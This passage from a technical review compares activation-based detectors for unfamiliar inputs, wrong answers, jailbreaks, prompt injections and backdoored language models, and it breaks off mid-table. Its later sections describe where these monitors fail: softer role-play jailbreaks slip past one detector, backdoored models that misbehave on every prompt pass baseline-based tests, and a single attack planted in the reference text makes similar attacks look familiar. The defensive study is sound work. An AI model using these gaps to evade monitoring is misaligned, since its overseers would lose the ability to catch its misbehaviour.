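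A bigger dictionary learns some of the features that a smaller one misses, but Engels and colleagues found that large and small SAEs reconstruct mostly the same tokens poorly. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, their fitted curve puts the unexplained variance at about 31% with 16,000 entries and 22% with a million, and it levels off at 18.6%. A test that uses reconstruction error as its score will tend to raise false alarms on the same kinds of ordinary text whatever the size of the dictionary.

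About 12% of the variance remained unexplained after adding the linear prediction of the error to the SAE's reconstruction, and this share barely changed with dictionary size. New SAEs trained on that remainder reconstructed it poorly and learned entries that were harder to interpret. Choosing the weights for each activation with a slower, more careful method reduced the remainder only slightly, so a poor encoder isn't the main cause.

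One correction is to fit the linear predictor on reference text and score only the error above its prediction. This would remove the part of the error that depends on which familiar content the text contains. It could also remove some signal, because the predictor may happen to predict high error on unfamiliar inputs. Engels and colleagues did not test this correction; they were studying SAEs rather than building a detector.

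SAEs also reconstruct early tokens more easily, which is why Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of each text. A short prompt could therefore look more familiar than a long one just because its tokens come early, so it is better to compare tokens at similar positions.

### What random dictionaries can do

If a dictionary of random directions reconstructs activations nearly as well as a trained one, good reconstruction isn't evidence that the SAE has learned the model's concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 73,728 dictionary entries, about 160 of them active at a time.

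| SAE | Explained variance |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 |
| Entries start random and can move only slightly | 0.79 |
| Encoder fixed at random values | 0.60 |
| Entries fixed at random directions | 0.58 |

Only the version with slightly movable entries came close to the trained SAE, and the fully fixed versions did clearly worse. The movable entries had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions, so they could turn by up to 37 degrees. In 2,304 dimensions, that leaves plenty of room for learning, so calling this version "random" is somewhat misleading.

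They still explained more than half the variance, which matters for a novelty test. A large dictionary can partly reconstruct almost any vector, because some of its entries will happen to point in roughly the same direction. For example, if a dictionary has 73,728 random entries in 2,304 dimensions, the 160 entries closest to a randomly chosen vector can, with well-chosen weights, account for roughly 43% of its squared length. A linear basis of 160 directions would account for 7% on average.

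An SAE's low error on familiar text doesn't guarantee a wider gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, because its error on unfamiliar inputs may fall too. The dictionary entries of a trained SAE probably cluster around familiar directions, so they may reconstruct a random vector less accurately than random entries would. An engineer can measure this by running random vectors of typical activation length through the SAE.

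Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. Rare but familiar content may therefore have no dictionary entry of its own, in which case the SAE has to build it from other entries or leave it in the reconstruction error.

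The objection weakens claims about what the entries mean more than it weakens the detectors. *At the Edge of Understanding* describes the additional active entries as spurious concepts, and the random baselines cast doubt on calling them concepts. But the paper's score doesn't depend on any entry having a clear meaning. SAEs that started from different random values learned different entries but gave nearly the same typo results. Running the energy score with a partly random dictionary would show whether training matters for detection.

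### The engineer rarely chooses the corpus

Training an SAE for a large model takes tens of millions of distinct activations or more, so most engineers will download one that someone else trained. The reference corpus is then the text that SAE was trained on. If it was trained on general web text, the SAE could reconstruct a banking assistant's activations on a request for a poem very well, even though the request is out of scope. With PCA, the engineer can fit the basis to banking requests in minutes.

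Shaheen and Mendelson avoid this problem by keeping the downloaded dictionary and learning only the transition counts from in-scope text. An engineer could adjust the energy score in a similar way by recomputing s and the frequencies pᵢ on banking requests, without retraining the SAE. Entries that are common on the web but rare in banking would then raise the score.

The frequencies need a lower limit because an entry that never appears in the new reference corpus has pᵢ = 0, which makes its weight infinite, so a single weak activation would trigger an alarm. A minimum of 1 in 10,000 caps the weight at about 9.2.

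### A dictionary built from poorly reconstructed activations

*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) describes a dictionary that takes less compute to build than a sparse autoencoder and links reconstruction error directly to novelty. Its entries are activations from a collection of prompts. ITDA starts with a few common activations and reconstructs each new one from the existing entries. If the squared error exceeds a threshold τ, it adds the new activation to the dictionary, scaled to length one.

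ITDA rebuilds an activation using matching pursuit. It picks the entry that lines up best with the activation, subtracts that entry's contribution, and repeats both steps on what remains, for a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the procedure can use up to two entries, and τ is 1. For (3, 4, 5), it subtracts 4 along the second axis and 3 along the first. This leaves (0, 0, 5), with a squared error of 25. The error exceeds τ, so ITDA adds (3, 4, 5)/√50 as a new entry. If (6, 8, 10) comes next, the new entry reconstructs it exactly, so the dictionary doesn't change.

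ITDA adds an activation to its dictionary only when the existing entries reconstruct it poorly, so the share of activations it adds from each new batch measures how close the dictionary is to saturation. Once that share is low enough, an engineer could freeze the dictionary and flag new inputs whose reconstruction error exceeds a threshold set on held-out text. Each entry is labeled with the prompt and token it came from, so someone investigating a flagged input could see which familiar texts it most resembles.

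Leask and colleagues designed ITDA for interpreting and comparing models, not for OOD detection. Building an ITDA dictionary took about 1% of the data and time needed to train an SAE, and they built dictionaries for models of 70 and 405 billion parameters on one consumer graphics card. When they replaced a model's activations with reconstructions, ITDA did about as well as an SAE or slightly worse on Pythia models, and much worse on Gemma 2. On Gemma 2, familiar text would therefore have a higher baseline error with ITDA than with an SAE.

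ITDA also lacks one of the SAE's advantages, because matching pursuit allows negative weights. An activation that points exactly opposite to a familiar one gets zero error, as it would with a linear basis.

The dictionary is also very sensitive to individual texts. One unusual activation among a million barely changes a PCA basis, but ITDA adds it to the dictionary if its error exceeds τ, and the test then treats any activation in the same direction as familiar. This is useful when the reference corpus contains a rare but legitimate kind of request. But if the corpus contains a spam message or an attack, a single copy is enough to stop the test from flagging others like it.

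## Does a large reconstruction error mean the model's answer is likely to be wrong?

A large reconstruction error is only weak evidence that the model's answer is wrong. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) ran the closest thing to a direct test, using a detector they describe as the reconstruction error of activations. On five of six question sets, it separated wrong answers from right ones no better than guessing. Other scores computed from activations do better, but most are trained on labelled wrong answers, and much of what they detect is already visible in the model's confidence.

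### Novelty and error can come apart

An input can be familiar or unfamiliar, and the answer can be right or wrong, which gives four cases.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | "What is the capital of France?" "Paris." | "How much of their brain do people use?" "Ten per cent." |
| Unfamiliar input | "A zorb holds 3 flims. How many flims do 4 zorbs hold?" "12." | "The capital of Epsilon is?" "Kaiyuan." |

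People repeat the claim about the brain so often that neither the question nor the answer looks unusual. The zorb question contains two invented words, but answering it only requires multiplying 3 by 4. The last example comes from *HARP* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2025), which asked a model for the capital of an invented place called Epsilon.

The choice of reference corpus further weakens the link between novelty and wrong answers. If the corpus contains only banking requests, the question about France counts as novel, but the model still knows the answer because its knowledge depends on its training data, not on the reference corpus.

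A detector that perfectly identifies unfamiliar questions can still be poor at identifying wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 10% of 800 familiar questions wrong and 30% of 200 unfamiliar ones. A detector that flags exactly the unfamiliar questions flags 60 of the 140 wrong answers, along with 140 right ones. Its AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones is 0.63. If the model declined to answer flagged questions, the error rate among its remaining answers would be 10% instead of 14%, but it would also withhold 140 right answers.

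Mahato and Ren (2026) point out the same problem for robots in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, where an unusual camera image may be harmless and an ordinary one may precede a failure. In their simulation, covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut a robot's successes from 57 to 17 in 100 attempts. When the image's colours were changed instead, the robot didn't fail in any of 100 attempts. This is odd because it failed 43 times with unaltered images, so something else may have differed between the runs.

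### What a useful score has to predict

A useful error score has to predict wrong answers within a single dataset, even after accounting for the model's own confidence.

Pooling datasets can make a score look good at predicting wrong answers when it can't do so within any one dataset. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 questions wrong on an easy, familiar dataset and 50 of 100 wrong on a hard, unfamiliar one. A score that depends only on the dataset, and is higher for the hard one, has an AUROC of 0.74 on the pooled questions but 0.5 within each dataset. Similarly, typos make text less familiar and lower a model's accuracy on exam questions, but this doesn't show that the least familiar questions are the ones it gets wrong.

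A similar problem can arise within one dataset if some questions are much harder than others. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tested several ways of predicting whether a program written by a language model is correct. The predictors carried over from one programming benchmark to another largely because they identified problems on which the model tends to fail. They were much worse at ranking several attempts at the same problem.

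A reconstruction error computed on the prompt can't rank different answers to that prompt, because they all follow from the same prompt activations and so get the same score. To tell right answers from wrong ones, the engineer has to compute the error on the answer's tokens.

A prompt score can still help decide whether to let the model answer. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used a classifier to predict, from the activation at the last prompt token, whether the model's first attempt at each of 444 programming tasks would pass. The classifier's AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. But it was trained on labelled passes and failures, and a reference basis is built without those labels.

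The model already assigns a probability to every token it writes, so reconstruction error helps predict wrong answers only if it adds information that those probabilities lack. To test this, an engineer can have the model answer a set of questions, grade the answers, and fit two predictors of correctness, one using only the token probabilities and the other using both the probabilities and the reconstruction error. The engineer can then compare the two predictors on new questions.

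### OOD scores at the last layer

In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) take two OOD scores for image classifiers and apply them to language models. They call any wrong answer a hallucination, although the word usually means a fluent statement that is false or unsupported.

Their method treats predicting each token as classification. The tokens are the categories, and each token's logit is the dot product of its weight vector with the last layer's input z, plus a constant. A language model given a question whose answer it hasn't learned will usually still produce an answer, just as an image classifier shown an unknown kind of object must still choose one of its categories.

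The first score, NCI, measures how well z lines up with the weight vector w of the most probable token:

NCI = w·(z − μ) / ‖z − μ‖,

where μ is the mean activation on the training data. The other score, fDBD, measures how far z would have to move before a different token became the most probable. For one alternative token, a lower bound on that distance is the difference between the two logits divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. If the logits are 10 and 7 and the weight vectors differ by a vector of length 1.5, the distance is at least 2. The method divides this bound by ‖z − μ‖ and averages over the most likely alternatives. Both scores are then averaged over all the tokens in the answer, and low values suggest an error.

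Estimating μ would require a representative sample of the training data. Developers often keep that data secret, and it is so large and varied that a small sample could be biased. Liu and colleagues instead use the point where the logits of all tokens are as equal as possible. If the last layer adds no constants, this point is the origin.

On CSQA, a set of commonsense questions, NCI reached an AUROC of 0.661 with this substitute and 0.628 with a mean estimated from CSQA's training questions. The difference is small, but it gives no reason to think a reference corpus would have helped.

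The table gives AUROCs on CSQA and two sets of mathematics questions, GSM8K and AQuA. Perplexity is the usual measure of confidence.

| Model | Questions | Perplexity | NCI | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | CSQA | 0.632 | 0.661 | 0.692 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 0.696 | 0.763 | 0.764 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AQuA | 0.729 | 0.744 | 0.762 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | CSQA | 0.619 | 0.716 | 0.725 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | GSM8K | 0.715 | 0.758 | 0.772 |
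| Qwen-2.5-7B | AQuA | 0.717 | 0.782 | 0.782 |

fDBD beat the best of ten other methods by one to five points in each row, without any training on wrong answers. Liu and colleagues note that the advantage can shrink on sets such as TriviaQA, where answers are often only a few tokens long.

These scores predict errors within a dataset. The experiments compare them with perplexity but don't combine the two, so it is less clear whether they add anything to confidence. With μ at the origin and no constants, NCI is the largest logit divided by the length of z. Language models normally rescale activations right before the last layer, which makes those lengths similar, so NCI should be close to the largest logit. It may therefore be a better way to measure the model's confidence. Neither score measures distance from a body of familiar text, so the results don't show that unfamiliar activations lead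 to wrong answers.

### A basis taken from the output weights

HARP is closer in form to the reconstruction test because it projects activations onto a fixed set of perpendicular directions. To find them, it applies singular value decomposition to the model's output matrix, whose rows are the tokens' weight vectors, as Zöngür and colleagues did for image classifiers. It keeps only the directions with the weakest effect on the logits. HARP worked best with 256 directions, about 6% of the 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. It needs no reference corpus, so saturation isn't an issue.

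Hu and colleagues call these directions the "reasoning subspace" because they theorize that the directions hold intermediate work that the model doesn't express in its next token, but the name is too strong. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) calls the weakest 5% of directions the "dark space" and cites a 2024 finding by Cancedda that the activation of a text's first token lies almost entirely within it. Massive activations also usually appear at the first token, so that token could dominate a squared length measured along these directions.

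HARP gives each token's 256 coordinates, rather than the squared length, to a small neural network trained on right and wrong answers, then takes the highest token score as the answer's score. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.928 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.929 for Llama-3.1-8B. The next-best methods reached 0.853 and 0.763.

To check that the choice of directions mattered, Hu and colleagues repeated the test with directions chosen at random from the same decomposition. They also tried the same number of features without any projection. NQ Open and TruthfulQA are two other sets of factual questions.

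| Features | Qwen, NQ Open | Qwen, TruthfulQA | Llama, NQ Open | Llama, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest directions | 0.840 | 0.881 | 0.894 | 0.885 |
| Random directions | 0.676 | 0.686 | 0.595 | 0.758 |
| No projection | 0.629 | 0.707 | 0.704 | 0.735 |

The weakest directions outperformed random ones by 13 to 30 points, so they seem to be an efficient choice if the classifier can use only a few hundred numbers. But the table has no row for a classifier that uses the whole activation. Each random set contains only a small share of the strong directions, so the control can't show whether the strong directions together hold the same information.

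The test questions also make the AUROCs hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues call a question "known" if at least one of ten sampled answers matches the reference answer. They trained on 75% of the known questions and tested on the remaining known questions and all the unknown ones. Every sampled answer to an unknown question is wrong, so a detector can score well by recognising questions that the model can't answer. That would be useful, but it is easier than telling a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

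### Do the weak directions add anything?

The missing comparison appears in a broader study of where a model's uncertainty can be observed, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*. It splits the last token's final hidden state h, which is the activation just before the output matrix, into two parts:

h_top = VVᵀh and h_tail = h − h_top.

The columns of V are the r directions to which the output matrix responds most strongly. Liang and colleagues subtracted each activation's projection onto these directions, as one does to compute a projection residual, but they took the basis from the output weights and did not centre the activations. They then trained classifiers, known as probes, to predict whether the model's answer was correct.

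A probe on the tail alone, meaning the weakly expressed directions, predicted correctness with a high AUROC. However, a probe on all of h was barely better than one on h_top alone, so the tail adds almost no information about correctness beyond what h_top provides.

An example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose the main part sorts 200 answers into two groups of 100, with 80% right in one and 30% right in the other. The tail contains a noisy copy of the group label that is correct for 90 answers in each group, and its errors are unrelated to whether the answers are right. Someone who sorts the answers using only the tail finds 75% right in one group and 35% in the other, so the tail looks useful. But within each of the original groups, the copy gives no further information about which answers are right.

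HARP's strong results could therefore occur even if the tail repeats information contained in the rest of the activation. For any score based on a residual, a high AUROC shows that the part of the activation outside the basis is related to errors, but not that it holds information missing from the part inside.

The result doesn't transfer directly to a basis fitted to a reference corpus. PCA leaves out low-variance directions, and Zöngür and colleagues found in an image classifier that these are not necessarily the directions that hardly affect the output. A PCA residual in a language model could therefore include some directions that strongly affect the output and miss some that hardly affect it. An engineer can repeat the experiment by training one probe on the part inside the reference basis, one on the residual, and one on both.

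Reconstruction error also discards much of the information a probe can use, because it reduces the residual's thousands of coordinates to one squared length. Two residuals of equal length get the same score even if one usually accompanies right answers and the other wrong ones. However, a linear probe can't compute a squared length, so its AUROC isn't a strict upper limit on the AUROC of reconstruction error.

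#### What the activation adds to confidence

Liang and colleagues also measured how much hidden states add to information from the model's output. They began with features describing the meanings of 20 sampled answers, then added token probabilities, and then hidden states. The table gives the AUROC at each stage for TriviaQA and PopQA, which require short free-form answers, and for MMLU, which is multiple choice.

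| Model | Questions | Meanings | With token probabilities | With hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.871 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | PopQA | 0.922 | 0.929 | 0.965 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MMLU | 0.796 | 0.803 | 0.807 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.882 | 0.894 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | PopQA | 0.893 | 0.899 | 0.907 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MMLU | 0.768 | 0.773 | 0.774 |

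Hidden states added 2.4 and 3.6 points for the Qwen chat model on the two free-form sets. In the other four rows, and on all three sets for the version of Qwen without chat training, they added less than one point. As a check, Liang and colleagues fixed the predictor based on output features and fitted only a correction from the hidden states. The gains were similar.

Reconstruction error is computed from hidden states without labels, so these gains are a rough guide to the most it could add. They depend on the probes, and a better probe might find more. They are also averages over all answers, and on the free-form questions, hidden states helped most with confident errors. A confidence threshold misses those errors, so an engineer who tests reconstruction error should report its AUROC separately for confident answers.

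### Tracking the spectrum without a fixed basis

*EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) instead tracks how the spread of the activations changes as the model generates text. At each step, it collects the activations of the most recent tokens from several early layers and computes the singular values of the resulting matrix. It summarises them in 22 numbers, such as the largest eigenvalues, the gaps between them, and how much the whole spectrum differs from that of random noise. A small recurrent network processes these summaries in order and learns from labelled examples to tell the two kinds of text apart.

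EigenTrack computes new directions for every window and uses only the variance along each. If all the activations in a window rotated together into directions never found in activations from familiar text, these variances (the eigenvalues) would stay the same and EigenTrack would detect no change. The relative reconstruction error against a fixed basis, however, could rise from 0 to 1. EigenTrack can also detect activations becoming more or less varied within the reference basis, a change that leaves the reconstruction error at zero.

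With its best type of recurrent network, EigenTrack had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.94 for detecting hallucinations and 0.85 to 0.96 for detecting OOD text. The OOD test compared general questions with legal ones, which is a large shift. On LLaMA-7B, EigenTrack scored 0.924, while a cosine distance that used no OOD examples for training scored 0.920. The hallucination and OOD classifiers each learned from their own labels, so the results don't show that unfamiliar inputs produce wrong answers.

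To create the hallucination examples, Ettori and colleagues paired each passage with either its real question or a random one, and another model judged the answers. A classifier could do well by detecting that the question doesn't match the passage, without learning anything about errors on sensible questions. Ettori and colleagues also write in one place that hallucinations raise the entropy of the spectrum and in another that they lower it, so it is unclear which change indicates an error.

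### How a benchmark can create success

Hussain and Kantarcioglu looked for flaws of this kind in benchmarks for hallucination detection. They compared 22 methods on six collections, using Llama-3.3-70B for the full comparison and eleven other models for a smaller one. In four of the collections, the prompt contains ready-made right and wrong answers. The model only reads the wrong answer, so its activations may have nothing in common with those that occur when it makes its own mistakes.

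Differences in length and format can also mislead here, for example if the wrong answers are full sentences and the right ones are single names.

HaluEval's wrong answers came from ChatGPT, and a baseline that compared only the wording of the answers reached an AUROC of 0.98. Hussain and Kantarcioglu then tested their own method, DRIFT, a classifier trained on how activations change between layers. Its AUROC was 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers and 0.62 when the model wrote its own.

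The detector they describe as reconstruction error is HaloScope, a 2024 method that fits a truncated singular value decomposition to training activations and scores what the decomposition leaves out. The table compares it with the wording baseline and with SAPLMA, a classifier trained on labelled activations from one layer.

| Collection | HaloScope | SAPLMA | Wording only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
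| MedHallu | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Legal questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| RAGTruth | 0.51 | 0.46 | – |
| HaluBench | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

HaloScope beat chance only on HaluBench, and even there it did worse than the wording baseline. SAPLMA reached 0.91 on HaluBench, so the activations contained information about wrong answers that HaloScope missed.

This is evidence against using reconstruction error to find wrong answers, but it isn't conclusive. Hu and colleagues describe HaloScope differently, as a decomposition followed by a trained probe, and report that it has an AUROC of 0.853 on TriviaQA. Ettori and colleagues report 0.861 on questions built from HaluEval. The models and questions differ, but part of the gap may come from how each group implemented the method.

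Some of the figures in *PARALLAX* also conflict. It states that all methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its main table lists one at 0.78 and another at 0.39. DRIFT's AUROC on MedHallu is 0.55 in one table and 0.89 in another. The printed formula for the wording baseline compares the right and wrong answers with each other, which gives the same number whichever answer is being tested, so the actual calculation must have been different. DRIFT's drop from 0.96 to 0.62 is more convincing than the exact ranking of the methods, because both scores come from the same method, with and without the ready-made answers.

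A model can be wrong about familiar material, as one result on TruthfulQA shows. The questions target common misconceptions, and one of the tested scores measures how much activations vary when the model answers the same question ten times. Its AUROC was 0.27, which means that activations tended to vary less for wrong answers than for right ones. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute this to myths that the model repeats confidently. Reconstruction error could also be lower for wrong answers if the reference corpus contains those myths, and an engineer without answers labelled right or wrong would have no way to know.

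### Deciding when to answer under a shift

An engineer may want to use selective answering, where the system answers only when the score suggests the answer is reliable and otherwise declines or passes the question to a person. This is most useful if it still works when the questions change.

One weakness of using reconstruction error to predict wrong answers is that a change in the type of question can raise the error for all questions at once. Suppose the reference corpus contains Python programs with an average relative error of 0.30, and the system declines anything above 0.40. If users switch to Java and the average rises to 0.45, the system will decline most requests, even if the model writes Java just as well as Python. Resetting the threshold using new texts would return the share of declined requests to its usual level, but we still wouldn't know whether those are the requests the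 model gets wrong.

Campos and colleagues tested scores for a similar decision. They asked a model whether a program was correct, then predicted whether its yes-or-no verdict could be trusted. They trained the predictors on one programming language or benchmark and tested them on another. None transferred reliably between benchmarks, so training on labelled examples doesn't remove the problem of distribution shift.

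One predictor did hold up better than the model's confidence when only the language changed. It also projects activations onto a small set of perpendicular directions, but it chooses them by their effect on the verdict. The procedure takes the activations h₁ and h₂ from two programs and replaces the part of h₁ that lies along the chosen directions with the corresponding part of h₂:

h = h₁ + RRᵀ(h₂ − h₁).

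The model then continues computing from h. Training adjusts R, whose columns are the directions, until the model gives the second program's verdict. A simple classifier then takes the coordinates of new activations along these directions and measures how clearly they indicate yes or no.

For Qwen3-Coder-30B, this predictor's AUROC was 0.09 higher than that of the model's confidence after a change of language and 0.11 higher without one. It was also 0.04 higher, on average, than that of the best predictor that didn't select directions by their effect on the verdict. The advantage was inconsistent for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, and after a change of benchmark. Campos and colleagues found that the gain came from the learned directions, not from the swapping itself. To predict errors, an engineer may do better by choosing directions by their effect on the answer than by how much familiar text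 varies along them.

A score that ranks errors well can still raise too many false alarms to be practical. Mahato and Ren trained a classifier on activations from the partly covered images to recognise the moments before a robot's failure. It reached an AUROC of 0.972 within failed attempts, although the training and test attempts began from the same starting positions. With the threshold set at the 95th percentile of scores from ordinary attempts, it raised an average of 3.3 separate warnings per ordinary attempt. Scoring every token of a language model's answer could also produce frequent false alarms.

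## Can the test catch attacks and hidden misbehaviour?

Detectors fitted only to ordinary prompts can catch many attacks on a language model, but on a busy service nearly all their alarms would be false. The published results below are for detectors that don't use plain reconstruction error, although they start the same way, by describing normal activations and looking for departures from them.

The test is appealing because the engineer doesn't need to know what an attack will look like. A classifier trained on past jailbreaks may miss new ones, and someone who downloads a model has no examples of a trigger that may be hidden in it. The test instead uses normal traffic, which is much easier to collect. If that traffic already contains attacks, the test may treat similar attacks as familiar. An attacker who knows how the test works can also make it less reliable.

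Most unusual prompts are harmless, and some harmful ones look ordinary. In a bank's assistant, the test may flag a question in Latin about mortgage rates but miss a polite request for a phishing email that tells customers to confirm their passwords. *TrajGuard* (2026), which monitors activations while a model writes its answer, therefore requires evidence of malice, not just a statistical deviation, before it blocks anything.

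### One direction from 200 safe prompts

*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* presents LatentBiopsy, the closest of these detectors to a reference basis. It takes the last token's activation from each of 200 safe prompts and finds their first principal direction, c. For a new activation a, it computes the angle

θ = arccos(a·c / ‖a‖).

It then fits a normal distribution to the safe prompts' angles. A new angle scores higher the further it lies from their mean, in either direction.

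With a single direction c and no centring, the relative reconstruction error would be sin²θ, where θ is the angle between the activation and c. This error is the same for θ and 180° − θ, so it loses information that the angle keeps. For example, if c is the first axis, the points (3, 4, 0) and (−3, 4, 0) have angles of 53 and 127 degrees, but both have a relative error of 0.64. LatentBiopsy can also flag an activation for lying unusually close to c, whereas its reconstruction error would be very low and it would count as very familiar.

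The experiment covered base, chat and "abliterated" versions of two small model families, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen2.5-0.5B. An abliterated model is a chat model whose weights have been edited to remove its ability to refuse. The table below shows the average angles for the two base models, with the corresponding relative errors in the last two columns.

| Model | Safe angle | Harmful angle | Safe error | Harmful error |
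|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1.16 rad | 1.81 rad | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.82 rad | 1.36 rad | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Reconstruction error from this one direction would hardly separate safe from harmful prompts in the second model, even though their angles are far apart.

The order of the angles may be reversed between the families only because the sign of a principal direction is arbitrary, though the paper treats the reversal as an unexplained difference. Both c and −c are equally valid, and switching between them turns θ into π − θ. With the opposite sign, the averages for Qwen2.5-0.5B become 1.32 for safe prompts and 1.78 for harmful ones, which is the same order as for Qwen3.5-0.8B. The detector's score is the same with either sign.

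Across the six models, LatentBiopsy separated 520 harmful prompts from 520 ordinary ones with an AUROC between 0.937 and 0.964. Removing a model's ability to refuse changed the AUROC by less than 0.005, so the signal doesn't depend on the model being about to refuse. Based on the published precision figures, catching 90% of the harmful prompts would mean flagging 7–13% of the ordinary ones.

#### Harmless but aggressive prompts

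The experiment also used 250 prompts from XSTest, which are harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The AUROC for telling harmful prompts from XSTest prompts was 1.000 in all six models. A random XSTest prompt scored higher than a random ordinary prompt about 30% of the time in the Qwen3.5 models and about 60% of the time in the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5. Violent wording therefore caused few additional false alarms, if any.

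The perfect score on every model may be due to a shortcut. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, and their angles had a standard deviation of only 0.03–0.05 radians, compared with 0.18–0.27 for safe prompts. The paper suggests that AdvBench prompts share a narrow template, which gives them nearly identical last-token activations.

Punctuation could contribute to this, because the detector uses only the last token. AdvBench consists mostly of commands without a final full stop, while XSTest consists mostly of questions. Unless a chat template gave every prompt the same ending, the detector could separate the two sets by their final punctuation alone. A more varied set of harmful prompts would test whether it can detect them in general.

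### Changes between layers

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* tests a detector called LCF against backdoors, jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions planted in a document or email that the model processes). LCF takes the change in the last token's activation from each layer to the next, standardises each entry as described earlier, and uses the length of the resulting vector as that layer's score. It then puts the scores on a common scale and computes a Mahalanobis distance over them, which accounts for how strongly the layers' scores normally vary together. LCF estimates all its reference statistics from 200 clean examples.

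Reconstruction error against a reference basis can miss changes that LCF detects. Suppose the basis spans the first two of three axes, and an activation normally moves from (3, 4, 0) to (4, 4, 0) between two layers. During an attack, it moves from (3, 4, 0) to (4, −4, 0). All these points have a reconstruction error of zero, but the change during the attack is (1, −8, 0) instead of (1, 0, 0), so LCF's score would be much higher.

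For the backdoor tests, the experimenters installed 14 backdoors in each of four models, using seven kinds of trigger and two kinds of misbehaviour. The last column of the table covers a separate test, in which malicious code was planted in the material for programming questions.

| Model | Triggered prompts missed | Ordinary prompts flagged | Planted code caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.4% | 12.5% | 43% |
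| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 15.2% | 88% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 14.8% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.8% | 15.7% | 100% |

LCF also caught every prompt injection written as plain text. The score tended to rise less when an injection added more text, so longer inputs don't explain this result. LCF caught 92–100% of jailbreaks based on a well-known role-play template, but as few as 62% of those with softer role-play.

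The false-alarm rates are high partly because the experimenters aimed for 10%. The actual rates were 12–16% in the backdoor tests and up to 22% in the jailbreak tests, and they attribute the excess to having only 200 calibration examples. The examples also have to match the deployment, because a general set of instructions didn't work as a reference for email or programming questions.

In a control test using plainly worded harmful requests without any jailbreak, LCF flagged 27% of the requests on Llama-3-8B and 92% on Qwen2.5-14B. On Llama, it seems to have responded mainly to the odd framing of a jailbreak rather than to the harm in the request. Missing a plain request may matter little if the model refuses it anyway, but an operator couldn't rely on LCF to find harmful requests in general.

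The best layer for separating attacks depended on the threat. Jailbreaks were clearest in early layers, prompt injections in middle layers and backdoors mostly in the later half. The paper calls this evidence preliminary, but it suggests that a basis fitted at one layer could work well against one threat and poorly against another.

Training on examples of attacks still helps. A classifier trained on labelled jailbreaks, separately for each model and type of attack, had an average AUROC 0.16 higher than LCF's on Llama-3-8B and 0.03 higher on Qwen2.5-14B, but it used 65 to 113 times as much compute per prompt.

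#### When the model misbehaves on ordinary prompts

Many of the table's worst figures come from two backdoored models, one Llama-3-8B and one Qwen2.5-14B, made with the same kind of attack. LCF missed about 77% of their triggered prompts. Both models also misbehaved on prompts without a trigger, so their clean and triggered activations nearly overlapped. Without these two models, the average miss rate falls to 4.2% for Llama and 1.3% for Qwen.

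The paper leaves them out of its headline averages because LCF assumes that a backdoor stays dormant on clean inputs. This fairly reflects what LCF can do, but an operator who downloads a model can't know whether the assumption holds. A model that always misbehaves will pass any test that defines normal by that model's own activations.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) examines what fine-tuning changed by comparing the fine-tuned model's weights with the original's. This requires the original weights, but it doesn't need reference prompts on which the model behaves well.

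### Models that answer by an unusual route

Sometimes the prompt and the answer both look normal, and only the way the model reached the answer is unusual. The problem of finding such cases is called mechanistic anomaly detection, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano introduced it in 2022. A detector learns what happens inside the model on trusted inputs and flags internal behaviour that differs from it.

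*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tested this with models fine-tuned to answer correctly when "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to use an unreliable rule when "Bob" did. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so you can't tell from the answer alone which method the model used. The detector was trained only on Alice's easy questions, then tested on whether it could tell Alice's hard questions from Bob's.

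Its average AUROC was 0.95, but every trusted prompt contained the name "Alice", so a detector could succeed based only on whether the name was present.

*Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes a harder version. It uses 16 names that call for Alice's behaviour and 16 that call for Bob's. The trusted prompts contain four of Alice's names and the easiest quarter of the questions. The test prompts contain the other twelve names from each group and the hardest quarter of the questions.

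EleutherAI reported these AUROCs for Mistral 7B, a model from 2023, after combining the scores from all layers.

| Task | Mahalanobis, all directions | Mahalanobis, leading directions only | Effects of attention heads |
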